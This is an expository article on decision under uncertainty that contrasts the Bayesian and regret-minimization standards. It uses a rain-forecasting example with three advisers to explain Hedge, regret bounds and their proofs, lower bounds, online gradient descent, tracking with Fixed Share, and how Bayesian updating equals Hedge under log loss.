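# Regret minimization and Bayesian choice: acting well with and without a prior

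## Two standards for choosing under uncertainty

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it does not know how its choices will turn out. There are two well-developed standards of good choice for agents that choose repeatedly and can learn between choices. Under the Bayesian standard, the agent puts probabilities on the ways the world might be, revises them as evidence arrives, and takes the option that does best on average under the revised probabilities. Under the regret standard, the agent fixes a set of strategies in advance and aims to do almost as well as the best of them, whatever happens, without putting probabilities on the ways the world might be.

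The second standard has several names. In *Low-Regret Learning* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi lists "prediction with expert advice", "individual-sequence prediction" and "on-line learning". He complains about the last because an algorithm can learn on-line with a goal other than low regret.

### The repeated decision problem

Suppose that a forecaster must say every evening whether it will rain the next day. She has three advisers, Ada, Ben and Carla. Each round of the problem runs as follows:

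1. Ada, Ben and Carla announce their forecasts.
2. The forecaster hears them and announces her own.
3. The next day comes, and everyone sees whether it rains.
4. The forecaster suffers a loss of 1 if she was wrong and 0 if she was right. Each adviser incurs a loss by the same rule.

Then the next round begins. A loss measures how badly a choice turned out, here as a number between 0 and 1. In another problem, it might be a commuter's travel time on the route she picked, rescaled to that range.

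*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), the standard textbook, presents this protocol in general form as a game between a forecaster and an environment. The events may come from a random process, a deterministic one, or an opponent who studies the forecaster and responds. Classical statistics would instead assume that a stable random process generates the weather, so that past frequencies are a guide to future ones. Writers in this field call whatever produces the events the "adversary", even when, like the weather, it has no ill will. An adversary is oblivious if it ignores the forecaster's past actions and adaptive if it responds to them.

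The forecaster's case is easy in two respects. She learns every day how well all the advice would have done, including the advice she ignored, and her forecasts don't affect the weather. The commuter, by contrast, learns the travel time only of the road she took, and her car adds to the traffic.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes act

A Bayesian forecaster begins with hypotheses. Suppose hers are that exactly one of the advisers, Ada, Ben or Carla, is reliable, and that the reliable one is right with probability 0.8 each day, independently of other days. If Ada is the reliable one, the chance of rain is 0.8 when she forecasts rain and 0.2 when she forecasts a dry day. The forecaster does not know which adviser is reliable, but gives Ada probability 0.5, Ben 0.3 and Carla 0.2. These probabilities are her prior. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) treats such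 probabilities as personal, meaning that they express the opinion of the person choosing, and two reasonable people may hold different ones.

On the first evening, Ada and Carla forecast rain and Ben forecasts a dry day. The forecaster's probability of rain is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.62. Her expected loss is 0.38 if she says "rain" and 0.62 if she says "dry". The Bayes act is the action with the lowest expected loss under her current probabilities, so she says "rain". Decision theorists more often speak of maximizing expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is. With utility 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one, maximizing expected utility gives the same act as minimizing expected loss.

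The day turns out dry. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigned to that outcome. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the posterior.

| Reliable adviser | Prior | Likelihood of a dry day | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (forecast rain) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Ben (forecast dry) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
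| Carla (forecast rain) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

If the advisers give the same forecasts on the second evening, the probability of a dry day becomes about 0.58, and the Bayes act changes from "rain" to "dry".

### Comparator class and regret

The regret standard measures the learner against a comparator class, which is a fixed set of strategies (also called experts in textbooks). Here the natural class is the three advisers. The table shows the Bayesian forecaster over five days, with each person's loss in brackets.

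| Day | Weather | Ada | Ben | Carla | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | rain (1) | dry (0) | rain (1) | rain (1) |
| 2 | rain | rain (0) | dry (1) | rain (0) | dry (1) |
| 3 | rain | dry (1) | dry (1) | rain (0) | dry (1) |
| 4 | dry | rain (1) | dry (0) | dry (0) | dry (0) |
| 5 | dry | dry (0) | rain (1) | dry (0) | dry (0) |
| Total loss | | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best comparator in hindsight:

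Regret after n rounds = (learner's total loss) − (smallest total loss of any comparator)

The forecaster lost 3 and Carla lost 1, so the regret is 2, or 0.4 a day. The calculation uses only the scores on the weather that occurred. The forecaster could not have known on the first evening that Carla would be the best adviser to follow, and her prior had put Carla last. By the end of the fifth day, her posterior probability for Carla had risen from 0.2 to 0.8.

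Regret depends heavily on the comparison class. Without Carla in the class, the same forecasts on the same five days would have had zero regret, even though the forecaster was wrong on three days. Against the two rules "always say rain" and "always say dry", the forecaster's regret is 1, because "always say dry" would have lost 2. Against the best possible sequence of daily forecasts, which loses nothing, it is 3.

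Comparing the learner with the best round-by-round sequence of actions is too demanding to be useful. Blum and Mansour show in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* that for any learner choosing among N actions, there is a sequence of T rounds on which it loses at least T(1 − 1/N) more than that best sequence. For a forecaster choosing between rain and dry, the gap is at least half the number of days, however long the forecasting continues. So the theory uses a weaker benchmark, most often the best single action or adviser followed from start to finish.

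A learner is no-regret if, on every sequence of events and advice, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that average regret per round falls to zero or below. The name is a little misleading because total regret may keep rising. If it grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 10 after 100 days and 100 after 10,000, but the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01 a day. A regret of 2 after five days therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster's method is no-regret.

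### What each standard promises

Suppose the three advisers really do have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the reliable one, and the reliable one really is right 80% of the time. Then no forecasting method makes fewer mistakes on average than taking the Bayes act every evening. (She can treat each day separately in this example because her forecasts affect neither the weather nor what she gets to see.) This guarantee depends entirely on the prior and the likelihoods, so if all three advisers are guessing, it implies nothing about how well she will do.

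The no-regret guarantee holds for every sequence, however the weather is generated, but it is weaker. In lecture notes for MIT's *Online Learning*, Sasha Rakhlin warns that the best comparator "might be quite bad", and describes this as the drawback of assuming no connection between today and tomorrow. If the best adviser is wrong on 45 days in 100, a forecaster can be wrong about that often and still fully meet the guarantee.

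The two standards also disagree about randomizing. Savage points out that a Bayesian never gains by randomizing between two acts, since the expected result of the mixture is a weighted average of the two acts' expected results and cannot beat the better one. Randomizing matters a great deal against an adversary. Someone who knew the forecaster's prior and controlled the weather could work out her forecast every evening and make her wrong every day, while one of the rules "always say rain" and "always say dry" would be right at least half the time. Blum and Mansour show more generally that for any learner that does not randomize, some sequence makes it lose on all T rounds while the best of N actions loses on at most T/N of them. A no-regret learner in this problem therefore has to choose her forecast at random, with probabilities that depend on the past. The guarantee applies to her expected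 loss when the adversary must settle each day's weather before the random draw.

Ada, Ben and Carla have played two roles, as hypotheses for the Bayesian and as comparators for the regret minimizer. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that a class of experts can often play both. Each expert can stand for the best forecaster under one possible state of nature, which makes the class a statistical model. Even if no expert in the class describes the world correctly, a regret guarantee ensures that the learner does nearly as well as the one that happened to fit best.

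### One-shot regret and cumulative regret

An older use of the word "regret" concerns a single decision. A person knows what each available act would yield in each state of the world but does not know which state is the actual one. The regret of an act in a given state is the payoff of the best act for that state minus the payoff of the act in question. Savage's minimax rule is to choose the act whose largest regret, over all states, is as small as possible. Savage called this quantity "loss" rather than "regret" because he thought "regret" was too emotionally charged and liable to suggest that the person eventually learns how large the shortfall was, which often does not happen.

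His simplest example is an even-money bet, such as one unit on rain tomorrow. Betting yields +1 if it rains and −1 if it does not, and declining yields 0 either way. The shortfall from betting is therefore 0 if it rains and 1 if it does not, while the shortfall from declining is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Deciding by a fair coin flip makes the expected shortfall ½ in both states, and no other way of choosing guarantees one that low.

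The subtraction is what separates this rule from the one Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, had proposed, which guards against the worst payoff itself. Savage illustrates the difference with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit for certain. Using it costs 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. A person who wants the largest possible loss of units to be as small as it can be replaces the ladder, since that caps the loss at 1 instead of 10, and goes on doing so however strongly a free test suggests that it is sound, because any test short of an infallible one leaves some risk of losing more than 1. Savage thought this absurd. Measured by shortfall, throwing away a sound ladder costs 2, so evidence that the ladder is sound can count for something. (He later came to regard minimax rules in general as ill-founded, and the objections to them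 belong to the dispute over whether a rational chooser must have a prior.)

Cumulative regret, the kind in the five-day table, differs from one-shot regret, and repeating the one-shot rule every day does not keep it small. If it rains for thirty days, a person who flips a coin each evening to decide whether to bet wins about 15 units, while someone who always bets wins 30. The gap grows by half a unit a day on average because the coin-flipper learns nothing from earlier days.

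Savage's rule can apply to whole seasons if we treat a complete strategy as one act and a complete run of weather as one state. But the rule measures each act's shortfall against the best act for the true state, which here means perfect foresight. For daily forecasts, the smallest guaranteed shortfall is then half the number of days, which flipping a coin every evening already achieves. Learning helps only when the benchmark is instead the best member of a fixed comparator class. "Minimax regret" then means the smallest worst-case regret that any learner can guarantee over the rounds, and the average per round can go to zero.

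### Early history

Savage proposed the one-shot rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), though he credited Wald with having more than foreshadowed it. The repeated version grew out of the statistician Herbert Robbins's work in the early 1950s on handling many similar decision problems together. In 1957 his student James Hannan published the first strategy with vanishing average regret. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) describes the strategy as playing, in each round, a smoothed version of the Bayes act against the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. (Hannan had been an army weather forecaster in wartime China, where he sometimes searched old records for days like the present one and forecast whatever had usually followed.) David Blackwell reached the same kind of result using a different method. His *An analog of the minimax theorem for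 vector payoffs* (1956) studies games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers, and its theory of approachability gives conditions under which a player can steer the average list into a target set whatever the opponent does. If the list holds the player's regret against each comparator, and the target is the set of lists with no positive entry, then reaching the target means having no regret. Few people understood what Hannan had done, which Gilliland and Ramamoorthi attribute partly to his cryptic style and notation, and in the 1990s other researchers published strategies of his type without recognizing them as his. By then computer scientists had come to the problem from machine learning. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, papers by De Santis, Markowsky and Wegman, by Littlestone and Warmuth, and by Vovk introduced prediction with expert advice and the family of exponential-weights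 rules that includes Hedge. According to Blum and Mansour, their main advance was in the number of comparators a learner could handle. The regret bounds now grew only with the logarithm of that number, so a learner could reasonably compete with a class of a million experts.

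## Guarantees that hold for every sequence of events

### Why a no-regret learner has to randomize

A no-regret guarantee covers every sequence of events, including one that an opponent builds while watching the learner. If a forecaster doesn't randomize, the opponent in the earlier example can work out her choice every evening and make her wrong on all T days. The better of the rules "always say rain" and "always say dry" is wrong on at most T/2 days, so her regret is at least T/2, and her average regret never falls below half an error a day.

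The argument covers every deterministic procedure, which is why Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls randomization essential in this setting. Such a procedure can fail even without an adversary who predicts its choices. The most natural one, Follow-the-Leader, copies whichever adviser has the best record so far. It does very well when each adviser's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one adviser is better on average than the rest, because the lead then changes only finitely many times. But *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple sequence on which it does badly. One adviser's losses run ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other's run 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. From the second round on, the adviser in the lead always loses, so Follow-the-Leader loses nearly every round while each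 adviser loses about half the time.

Randomizing protects her because the adversary can't tell whether she will say "rain" tonight, even knowing that she will say it with probability 0.7. Tossing a fair coin every evening is not enough, since it ignores the record. Her probabilities have to respond to the record, but only gradually.

Blum and Mansour show that a forecaster's error bound depends heavily on how she follows the leading advisers. Suppose there are ten advisers and 1,000 days, and the best adviser is wrong on 100 of them. Their bound for Follow-the-Leader with a fixed tie-breaking rule is 1,009 errors, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the number of days. If the forecaster instead picks at random among the advisers tied for the lead, the bound drops to 333. But this rule still gives no weight to an adviser one error behind the leaders, so when few leaders are left, each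 mistake by one of them has a high chance of being the forecaster's mistake too. Hedge lowers an adviser's weight gradually, and its bound in the same case is 134.

### The algorithm

Hedge needs N experts, losses between 0 and 1, and a positive learning rate η (eta), which sets how sharply the learner reacts to losses.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick one expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
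3. When the losses are known, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss).
4. Go back to step 2.

An expert's weight after any round is e^(−η × its total loss so far). With η = ln 2, or about 0.69, each error halves the weight, which makes the arithmetic easy. Here is Hedge on the same five days of forecasts from Ada, Ben and Carla, with the weights at the start of each day.

| Day | Ada | Ben | Carla | Total weight | Wrong that day | Expected loss |
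|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Ada, Carla | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | Ben | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | Ada, Ben | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | Ada | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.875 | Ben | 0.29 |
| End | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.75 | | 2.37 in all |

The expected loss is the share of the total weight on advisers who turn out to be wrong. Carla lost 1 over the five days, so the expected regret is 1.37.

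### The proof

The proof tracks the experts' total weight. Whenever the learner expects to lose something, the total weight shrinks, because the experts she was likely to follow lost weight. But the total cannot shrink below the weight of the best expert (Carla's 1/2 in the table). So if the best expert loses little, the learner cannot lose much more.

Let h be the learner's expected loss in a round, H its sum over all T rounds, and L* the total loss of the best expert. The total weight starts at N.

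**The ceiling.** In one round, the new total weight divided by the old is the average of e^(−η × loss) over the learner's random choice of expert. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, bounds such averages. If X is a random number between 0 and 1 with mean h, then

average of e^(−ηX) ≤ e^(−ηh + η²/8)

The reason is that the logarithm of the left side, seen as a function of η, starts at 0 with slope −h. Its curvature is the variance of a number between 0 and 1, which never exceeds 1/4, so the logarithm rises above the straight line −ηh by at most half of η²/4. Multiplying the T one-round ratios together gives

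final total weight ≤ N × e^(−ηH + η²T/8)

**The floor.** The final total includes the best expert's own weight, so

final total weight ≥ e^(−ηL*)

**Putting them together.** The floor cannot exceed the ceiling. Taking logarithms, dividing by η and rearranging gives

H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The left side is the expected regret. For the five days in the table, the right side is 1.58 + 0.43 = 2.02, which is above the regret of 1.37 that occurred.

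The proof assumes nothing about how the events came about. The only probabilities in it are those of the learner's random draws, and the losses in each round may depend on anything that happened before her draw, including the weights.

The two terms pull η in opposite directions. If η is small, the learner takes a long time to abandon bad experts, and the first term is large. If η is large, she reacts to every stroke of luck, and the second term is large (as η goes to infinity, Hedge becomes Follow-the-Leader). The sum is smallest when the terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

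expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

de Rooij and colleagues prove the bound with this constant. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, takes an easier route, replacing Hoeffding's lemma with the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for positive x, and pays for the convenience with a bound twice as large.

The learner has to know T to set η. If she doesn't, she can guess a horizon, run Hedge with the matching η, and restart with double the horizon each time she reaches the end of the current one. This "doubling trick" keeps the square-root growth but multiplies the bound by a constant, at most about 3.4. Methods that lower η a little each round increase the bound by a smaller factor.

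### How large the bound is, and why no learner can beat it

Over 1,000 rounds with 10 experts, the best learning rate is about 0.14 and the regret is at most 34. With a billion experts, the learning rate is 0.41 and the regret is at most 102. The bound only triples because it is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of experts, and that logarithm is nine times larger. If the best of the billion experts is wrong in 300 rounds, the forecaster's expected number of mistakes is at most 402.

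These figures are for her expected number of errors, and her actual number also depends on her random draws. If she draws independently each day, the chance that luck in the draws adds more than 39 errors over 1,000 days is at most 5%. The bound also assumes that she sees how all the advice turned out. If she sees only the result of the advice she took, Seldin gives a bound larger by a factor of √N.

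No algorithm can guarantee much less regret than Hedge. Suppose each expert's loss in each round is 0 or 1, decided by an independent fair coin toss. Whatever the learner does, her expected loss over T rounds is T/2. Each expert's expected loss is also T/2, but regret compares her with whichever expert turns out best, and that expert's loss is lower on average. As Seldin puts it, the competitor gets K tries, where K is the number of experts, and the algorithm gets one. Over 1,000 rounds, the best expert's loss is on average about 24 below 500 with 10 experts, and about 96 below with a billion. Since the learner's regret averages that much over random sequences, it must be at least that large on some sequence.

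As T and N grow, this luck premium approaches √((T/2) ln N), which is the bound for Hedge. So Hedge has the smallest worst-case regret possible, up to a factor that tends to 1. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning with Expert Advice* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) gives an explicit lower bound for finite T and N, which the limit alone does not provide. It has the same leading constant but is loose at everyday sizes. For 1,000 rounds and a billion experts, it gives about 19, while a direct calculation gives 96.

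The forecaster can also use the construction to judge a good adviser's record. If all one billion advisers are guessing, the best will still make only about 404 errors in 1,000, and the forecaster is then guaranteed no more than 506. A large class is therefore useful only if its best member makes fewer errors than the best of equally many guessers would. The problem is worse over short periods. When T is smaller than log₂ N, which with a billion experts means the first 29 days, Blum and Mansour construct losses for which some expert is perfect and every learner expects to lose half the time.

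Most data are not chosen to hurt the learner. On easy data, the regret of Follow-the-Leader stops growing, while Hedge with the worst-case learning rate typically keeps accumulating regret at the square-root rate. De Rooij and colleagues designed FlipFlop, which alternates between Follow-the-Leader and a version of Hedge that tunes itself. Its regret stays within a constant factor of the smaller of Follow-the-Leader's regret and the worst-case bound for the self-tuning Hedge.

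### Online gradient descent

Hedge chooses from a finite list, but many decisions are points on a continuous scale, such as a probability of rain or the coefficients in a forecasting formula. Online gradient descent, which Martin Zinkevich analysed in 2003, handles these decisions when the set of options and each round's loss function are convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. After each round, the learner moves her choice a small step in the direction in which that round's loss falls fastest. If the step takes her outside the set, she moves to the nearest point inside it. Let D be the largest distance between two options and G the steepest slope of any loss. If each step is D/(G√T) times the slope, her regret over T rounds is at most DG√T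 against every fixed option. The proof resembles the one for Hedge, but uses squared distance to the comparator in place of total weight. Whenever she does worse than the comparator in a round, convexity means that the downhill direction points partly towards it, so the step brings her closer, apart from a small overshoot. Her total progress is limited because she starts at most D away. For a forecaster who says "rain" with probability p, the chance of error is p on a dry day and 1 − p on a wet one, so D and G are both 1. Over 1,000 days, she raises p by about 0.03 after every wet day and lowers it by the same amount after every dry one, keeping it between 0 and 1, and her regret is at most 32. This bound holds against all of the infinitely many fixed probabilities from 0 to 1, because it depends on the size of the set and the steepness of the losses instead of the number of experts.

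### Is the guarantee "prior-free"?

Guarantees like these are only as useful as the best expert in a class that someone has to supply, even though people often describe them as free of assumptions about the world. *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) describes the aim as predicting well without any assumption about how the data arise, then defines "well" in the next sentence as comparably to the best expert in a given class.

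A forecaster cannot guarantee good predictions by including every possible expert. For T days of rain or no rain there are 2^T possible sequences, so suppose there is an expert for each one, who predicts that sequence whatever happens. One of these experts will be right every day, but the forecaster cannot be guaranteed to come close to that expert's record, because she would then be predicting the weather accurately without knowing anything about it.

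The bound shows why this fails. The logarithm of 2^T is T ln 2, so

√((T/2) × T ln 2) ≈ 0.59 T

Over 1,000 days, she is guaranteed to make at most 589 more errors than an expert who makes none, while a fair coin would make 500 errors on average. Hedge does a little better than its bound, but only because using it on this class is equivalent to tossing a fair coin. Whatever the weather has been, the experts who have made the same forecasts so far split evenly over tomorrow, so she says "rain" with probability one half every evening. No other method can guarantee fewer errors on average, since every forecaster is wrong half the time on average when the weather is random.

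So the class has to leave out some rules. It can still be very large, and can even grow with the number of rounds T, as long as the logarithm of its size grows more slowly than T. An intermediate example is the class of all rules that forecast tomorrow's weather from the last k days. There are 2^k possible patterns of k days, and a rule assigns a forecast to each, so there are 2^(2^k) rules. The forecaster doesn't need to store a weight for each rule, because Hedge on this class amounts to keeping one pair of weights, for "rain" and "dry", for each pattern. For the guarantee to beat a coin flip, the best rule must make fewer errors than the number in the last column.

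| Days of memory (k) | Number of rules | Regret bound over 1,000 days | Best rule must make fewer errors than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 19 | 481 |
| 1 | 4 | 26 | 474 |
| 3 | 256 | 53 | 447 |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 105 | 395 |
| 8 | about 10^77 | 298 | 202 |
| 10 | about 10^308 | 596 | impossible |

Each larger class contains the smaller ones, so its best rule is at least as good as theirs. But the regret bound also rises, and the forecaster cares about the sum of the best rule's errors and the bound. If the weather has a three-day rhythm, k = 3 is a good choice and k = 0 ignores the rhythm. If it has none, the extra rules add 34 errors to the bound with no benefit. She has to choose k before she sees the data. Unequal initial weights let her include all the classes, with a larger regret bound for the complicated ones, but then she has to choose the weights.

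For some infinite classes of rules, no learner can come close to matching the best rule on every sequence. Even a simple class can have this problem. Suppose each rule says "rain if the barometer is at or below some cutoff", where readings and cutoffs are any numbers between 0 and 1. An adversary who controls the readings starts with 0.5 and tosses a coin for the weather. If it rains, the cutoffs that fit are 0.5 or above, and the next reading is 0.75. If it stays dry, they are below 0.5, and the next reading is 0.25. The adversary keeps halving the remaining range in this way, so some cutoff always fits the whole record. But the learner is wrong half the time on average, because each outcome is a coin toss.

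Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, explain that a learner facing an unrestricted adversary can match a class of yes-or-no rules exactly when the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the greatest number of rounds that a game like the barometer one can continue with every possible run of answers fitting some rule in the class. Blanchard and Kpotufe call the classes with finite dimension "somewhat contrived". The cutoff rules have infinite dimension, but they are easy to learn if the readings are instead independent draws from one fixed distribution.

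Rounding the barometer to 100 steps also helps the forecaster, because it leaves only 101 distinct cutoffs and limits her regret over 1,000 days to at most 48. With finer readings and no restriction on the class, she has to assume something about where the readings come from, but a mild assumption is enough. For example, the cutoff rules are learnable again against "smoothed" adversaries, which may choose a new distribution for every reading but may not concentrate probability on very narrow ranges. For linear rules, which include the cutoffs, Blanchard and Kpotufe show that a single learner succeeds under every restriction that makes success possible, so one of these restrictions has to hold, but the forecaster does not have to know which. Wu and colleagues think that real environments usually lie between fully adversarial and fully random.

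Defenders of the regret standard can reasonably reply that choosing a class is a different kind of assumption from choosing a prior. It concerns which strategies are worth matching, not how the data arise. If all three advisers turn out to be guessing, the Bayesian forecaster's guarantee no longer holds. A forecaster using Hedge on the same advisers is still guaranteed to make at most 23 more errors than the best of them in 1,000 days, because that bound holds whatever the advisers do.

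The guarantee always holds, but it may be of little use to the forecaster if even the best expert is guessing. Whether that happens depends on the weather and the experts. Someone who chooses experts that use the previous three days' weather over experts that ignore past weather presumably thinks the past helps predict the future. So the theorem needs no prior, but a person who expects to forecast well by using it is relying on a belief that some expert in the class will forecast well. That belief is weaker than a Bayesian's, since it involves no probabilities and she doesn't need to explain why the successful expert succeeds.

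### Comparators that switch

So far, the comparator has always been a single expert followed from the first round to the last. Suppose the experts are "always say rain" and "always say dry", and 500 dry days are followed by 500 wet ones. Each expert is wrong on 500 days. A forecaster using Hedge with the recommended learning rate soon settles on "dry". By the start of the wet season, the weight on "rain" is so small that it needs nearly 500 wet days to catch up, so she is wrong through almost the whole season. She makes about 500 errors, but the best expert also makes 500, so her regret is about zero and she meets the guarantee.

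The remedy is a richer comparator class of strategies that follow one expert for a while, then another, and so on. Regret against the best of these is called tracking regret. In the example, the strategy that switches once, on day 501, makes no errors. Over 1,000 days, 1,998 strategies switch exactly once between the two experts, and running Hedge on all of them would keep the regret below 62.

Listing the strategies soon becomes impossible, though, since 10 experts and four switches already give about 2.7 quadrillion. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) credits Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth with the first work on a best expert that changes over time. Their algorithm, Fixed Share, needs only one weight per expert. It adds a step to Hedge. After each round's update, it takes a small fraction α of each expert's weight and divides it equally among the other experts. This keeps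 any expert's weight from falling too far behind. In the example, with α at about 0.001 and a suitable learning rate, "rain" needs about 19 wet days to catch up instead of nearly 500. Fixed Share is guaranteed to make at most 66 more errors than the strategy that switches once, which makes none.

The cost of tracking has two parts, one for which experts the comparator uses and one for when it switches. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) separates them in the same way. For a comparator with m segments (and so m − 1 switches), and with α set to the true switching rate (m − 1)/(T − 1), the quantity

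ln N + (m − 1) ln(N − 1) + (T − 1) × [−α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α)]

takes the place of ln N in the bound for Hedge. With 10 experts over 1,000 days, the bounds are as follows.

| Segments | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34 |
| 5 | 136 |
| 20 | 263 |
| 50 | 391 |
| 100 | 521 |

A comparator that changes expert every 50 days is still worth competing with if it is good enough. If it changes every 10 days, the guarantee is again weaker than the one you get from flipping a coin. Tracking therefore has the same trade-off as memory, because the more often the comparator may switch, the closer the class comes to containing every sequence.

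The figures in the table also assume that the learner knew the switching rate in advance. If she sets α too high, she incurs extra loss every day because the algorithm keeps moving weight away from an expert that should keep it. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) describes an alternative, the switch distribution, in which the chance of a switch declines over time. Its analysis uses log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened), and the extra loss depends on when the last switch occurs, not on the total number of rounds. If the best expert eventually stops changing, the extra loss stops growing. When there are many switches, the guarantee is somewhat weaker than that of a well-tuned Fixed Share.

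Fixed Share also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of switches. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) uses a result that bounds Fixed Share's regret on every stretch of up to τ consecutive rounds by 2 ln(Nτ)/η + ητ. For the two weather rules and stretches of 500 days, the best η makes this 166. So in any 500-day period, including the wet season, the forecaster's expected number of errors is at most 166 more than that of the best rule for that period. If changing experts is expensive, as it is for a firm that pays each time it changes supplier, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the cost of a change.

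## Bayesian updating as a regret-minimizing rule

Hedge and Bayes' rule both move weight towards whatever has predicted well, and they are the same calculation when forecasts are scored by log loss. So far the forecaster has had to say "rain" or "dry". Suppose she announces a probability instead. Her log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she announces a 0.8 chance of rain, she loses 0.22 nats when it rains and 1.61 nats when it doesn't. Someone who announces 0.5 every day loses 0.69 nats a day whatever the weather. Log loss has no upper limit, and the loss is infinite if she gave probability zero to what happened.

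### The same calculation

Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss). If the loss is log loss and the learning rate η is 1, the multiplier is e^(ln p), which equals p, the probability that the expert gave to what happened. Bayes' rule multiplies by the same number, the likelihood. So if the forecaster starts with her earlier prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on Ada, Ben and Carla as the reliable adviser, her rescaled weights match her posterior after every day. De Rooij and colleagues point out that the total weight is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the whole weighted collection of experts gave to the data.

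The two methods still differ in how the forecaster uses the weights. Under Hedge she uses them to pick one expert at random and copies its forecast, which would have given her an expected loss of 1.19 nats on the dry first day of the earlier example. A Bayesian uses them to average the experts' probabilities. The average gave a dry day a probability of 0.38, for a loss of 0.97 nats. Under log loss, the loss of the average forecast is never more than the expected loss from copying an expert at random, because the curve of −ln p bends upwards.

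### A regret bound that does not grow

Let the weights start with a total of 1. The probability that the Bayesian mixture gives to a day's weather equals the total weight after that day divided by the total before it. When we multiply these fractions over all the days, everything cancels except the final total. So

mixture's probability for the whole record = sum over all hypotheses of (prior × hypothesis's probability for the whole record)

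A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Keeping only the term for hypothesis i and taking minus logarithms gives

mixture's total log loss ≤ total log loss of i + ln(1 / prior of i)

That is the whole proof. It holds on every sequence, and it nowhere assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. With ten equally weighted forecasters, the mixture's regret is at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats, after a thousand days or after a million. The corresponding bound for Hedge on right-or-wrong forecasts was 34 errors after 1,000 days, and it kept growing. (*Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) lists the logarithmic bound for finite classes as well known.)

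Bayes' rule also gives the exact difference. The posterior of hypothesis i is its own term in the sum divided by the total, so rearranging gives

mixture's total log loss − total log loss of i = ln(posterior of i / prior of i)

Over the five days in the first table, the mixture lost 3.89 nats and the hypothesis favouring Carla lost 2.50. The difference, 1.39, is the logarithm of 4, the factor by which Carla's probability rose, from 0.2 to 0.8. The inequality follows because no posterior can exceed 1.

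No method can guarantee regret below 2.30 nats against every set of ten forecasters. Suppose each forecaster is certain of a different sequence. The probabilities that a learner gives to those ten sequences add up to at most 1, so at least one sequence gets a probability of a tenth or less. If that sequence occurs, the learner loses at least 2.30 nats, while the forecaster who was certain of it loses nothing.

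The bound stays constant because the learner can announce a compromise between the experts, and log loss is curved enough for the compromise to help. Wu and colleagues measure this curvature by finding the values of α for which e^(−α × loss) is a concave function of the forecast, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Log loss meets this condition with α = 1, and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the announced probabilities and the outcome, meets it with α = 1/4. Setting η = α and announcing the weighted average keeps regret below (ln N)/α by the same cancellation, so with ten forecasters the Brier regret is at most 9.2. If a forecaster instead says "rain" at random with probability p, the chance of error is linear in p. No positive α works for a linear loss, and worst-case regret then has to grow with the square root of time.

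### What the initial weights mean

A hypothesis's prior probability enters the bound only as an allowance, the maximum number of nats by which the forecaster can fall behind that hypothesis. Ada's allowance is 0.69, Ben's is 1.20 and Carla's is 1.61. Since the prior probabilities add up to 1, the forecaster can't lower one allowance without raising another.

Someone who thinks none of the three hypotheses is true can still choose allowances by deciding which hypotheses she would most regret trailing. She may favour one because it is simple or has worked elsewhere. *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models*, by Kakade, Seeger and Foster, calls the probabilities in a Bayesian model "working assumptions", which produce a forecasting strategy but are not used in the proof that it does well. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) describes its algorithm as virtually identical to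 Bayes' rule. The main difference is that the experts need not follow any strategy, so Ada could study the sky one day and toss a coin the next.

The meaning of the posterior also depends on whether the forecaster believes the model. If so, Carla's 0.8 is the probability that Carla is the reliable adviser. Otherwise, it summarizes how well Carla's forecasts did relative to the others', adjusted for the starting weights. Even if all three advisers are guessing, one of them will sometimes hold nearly all the weight.

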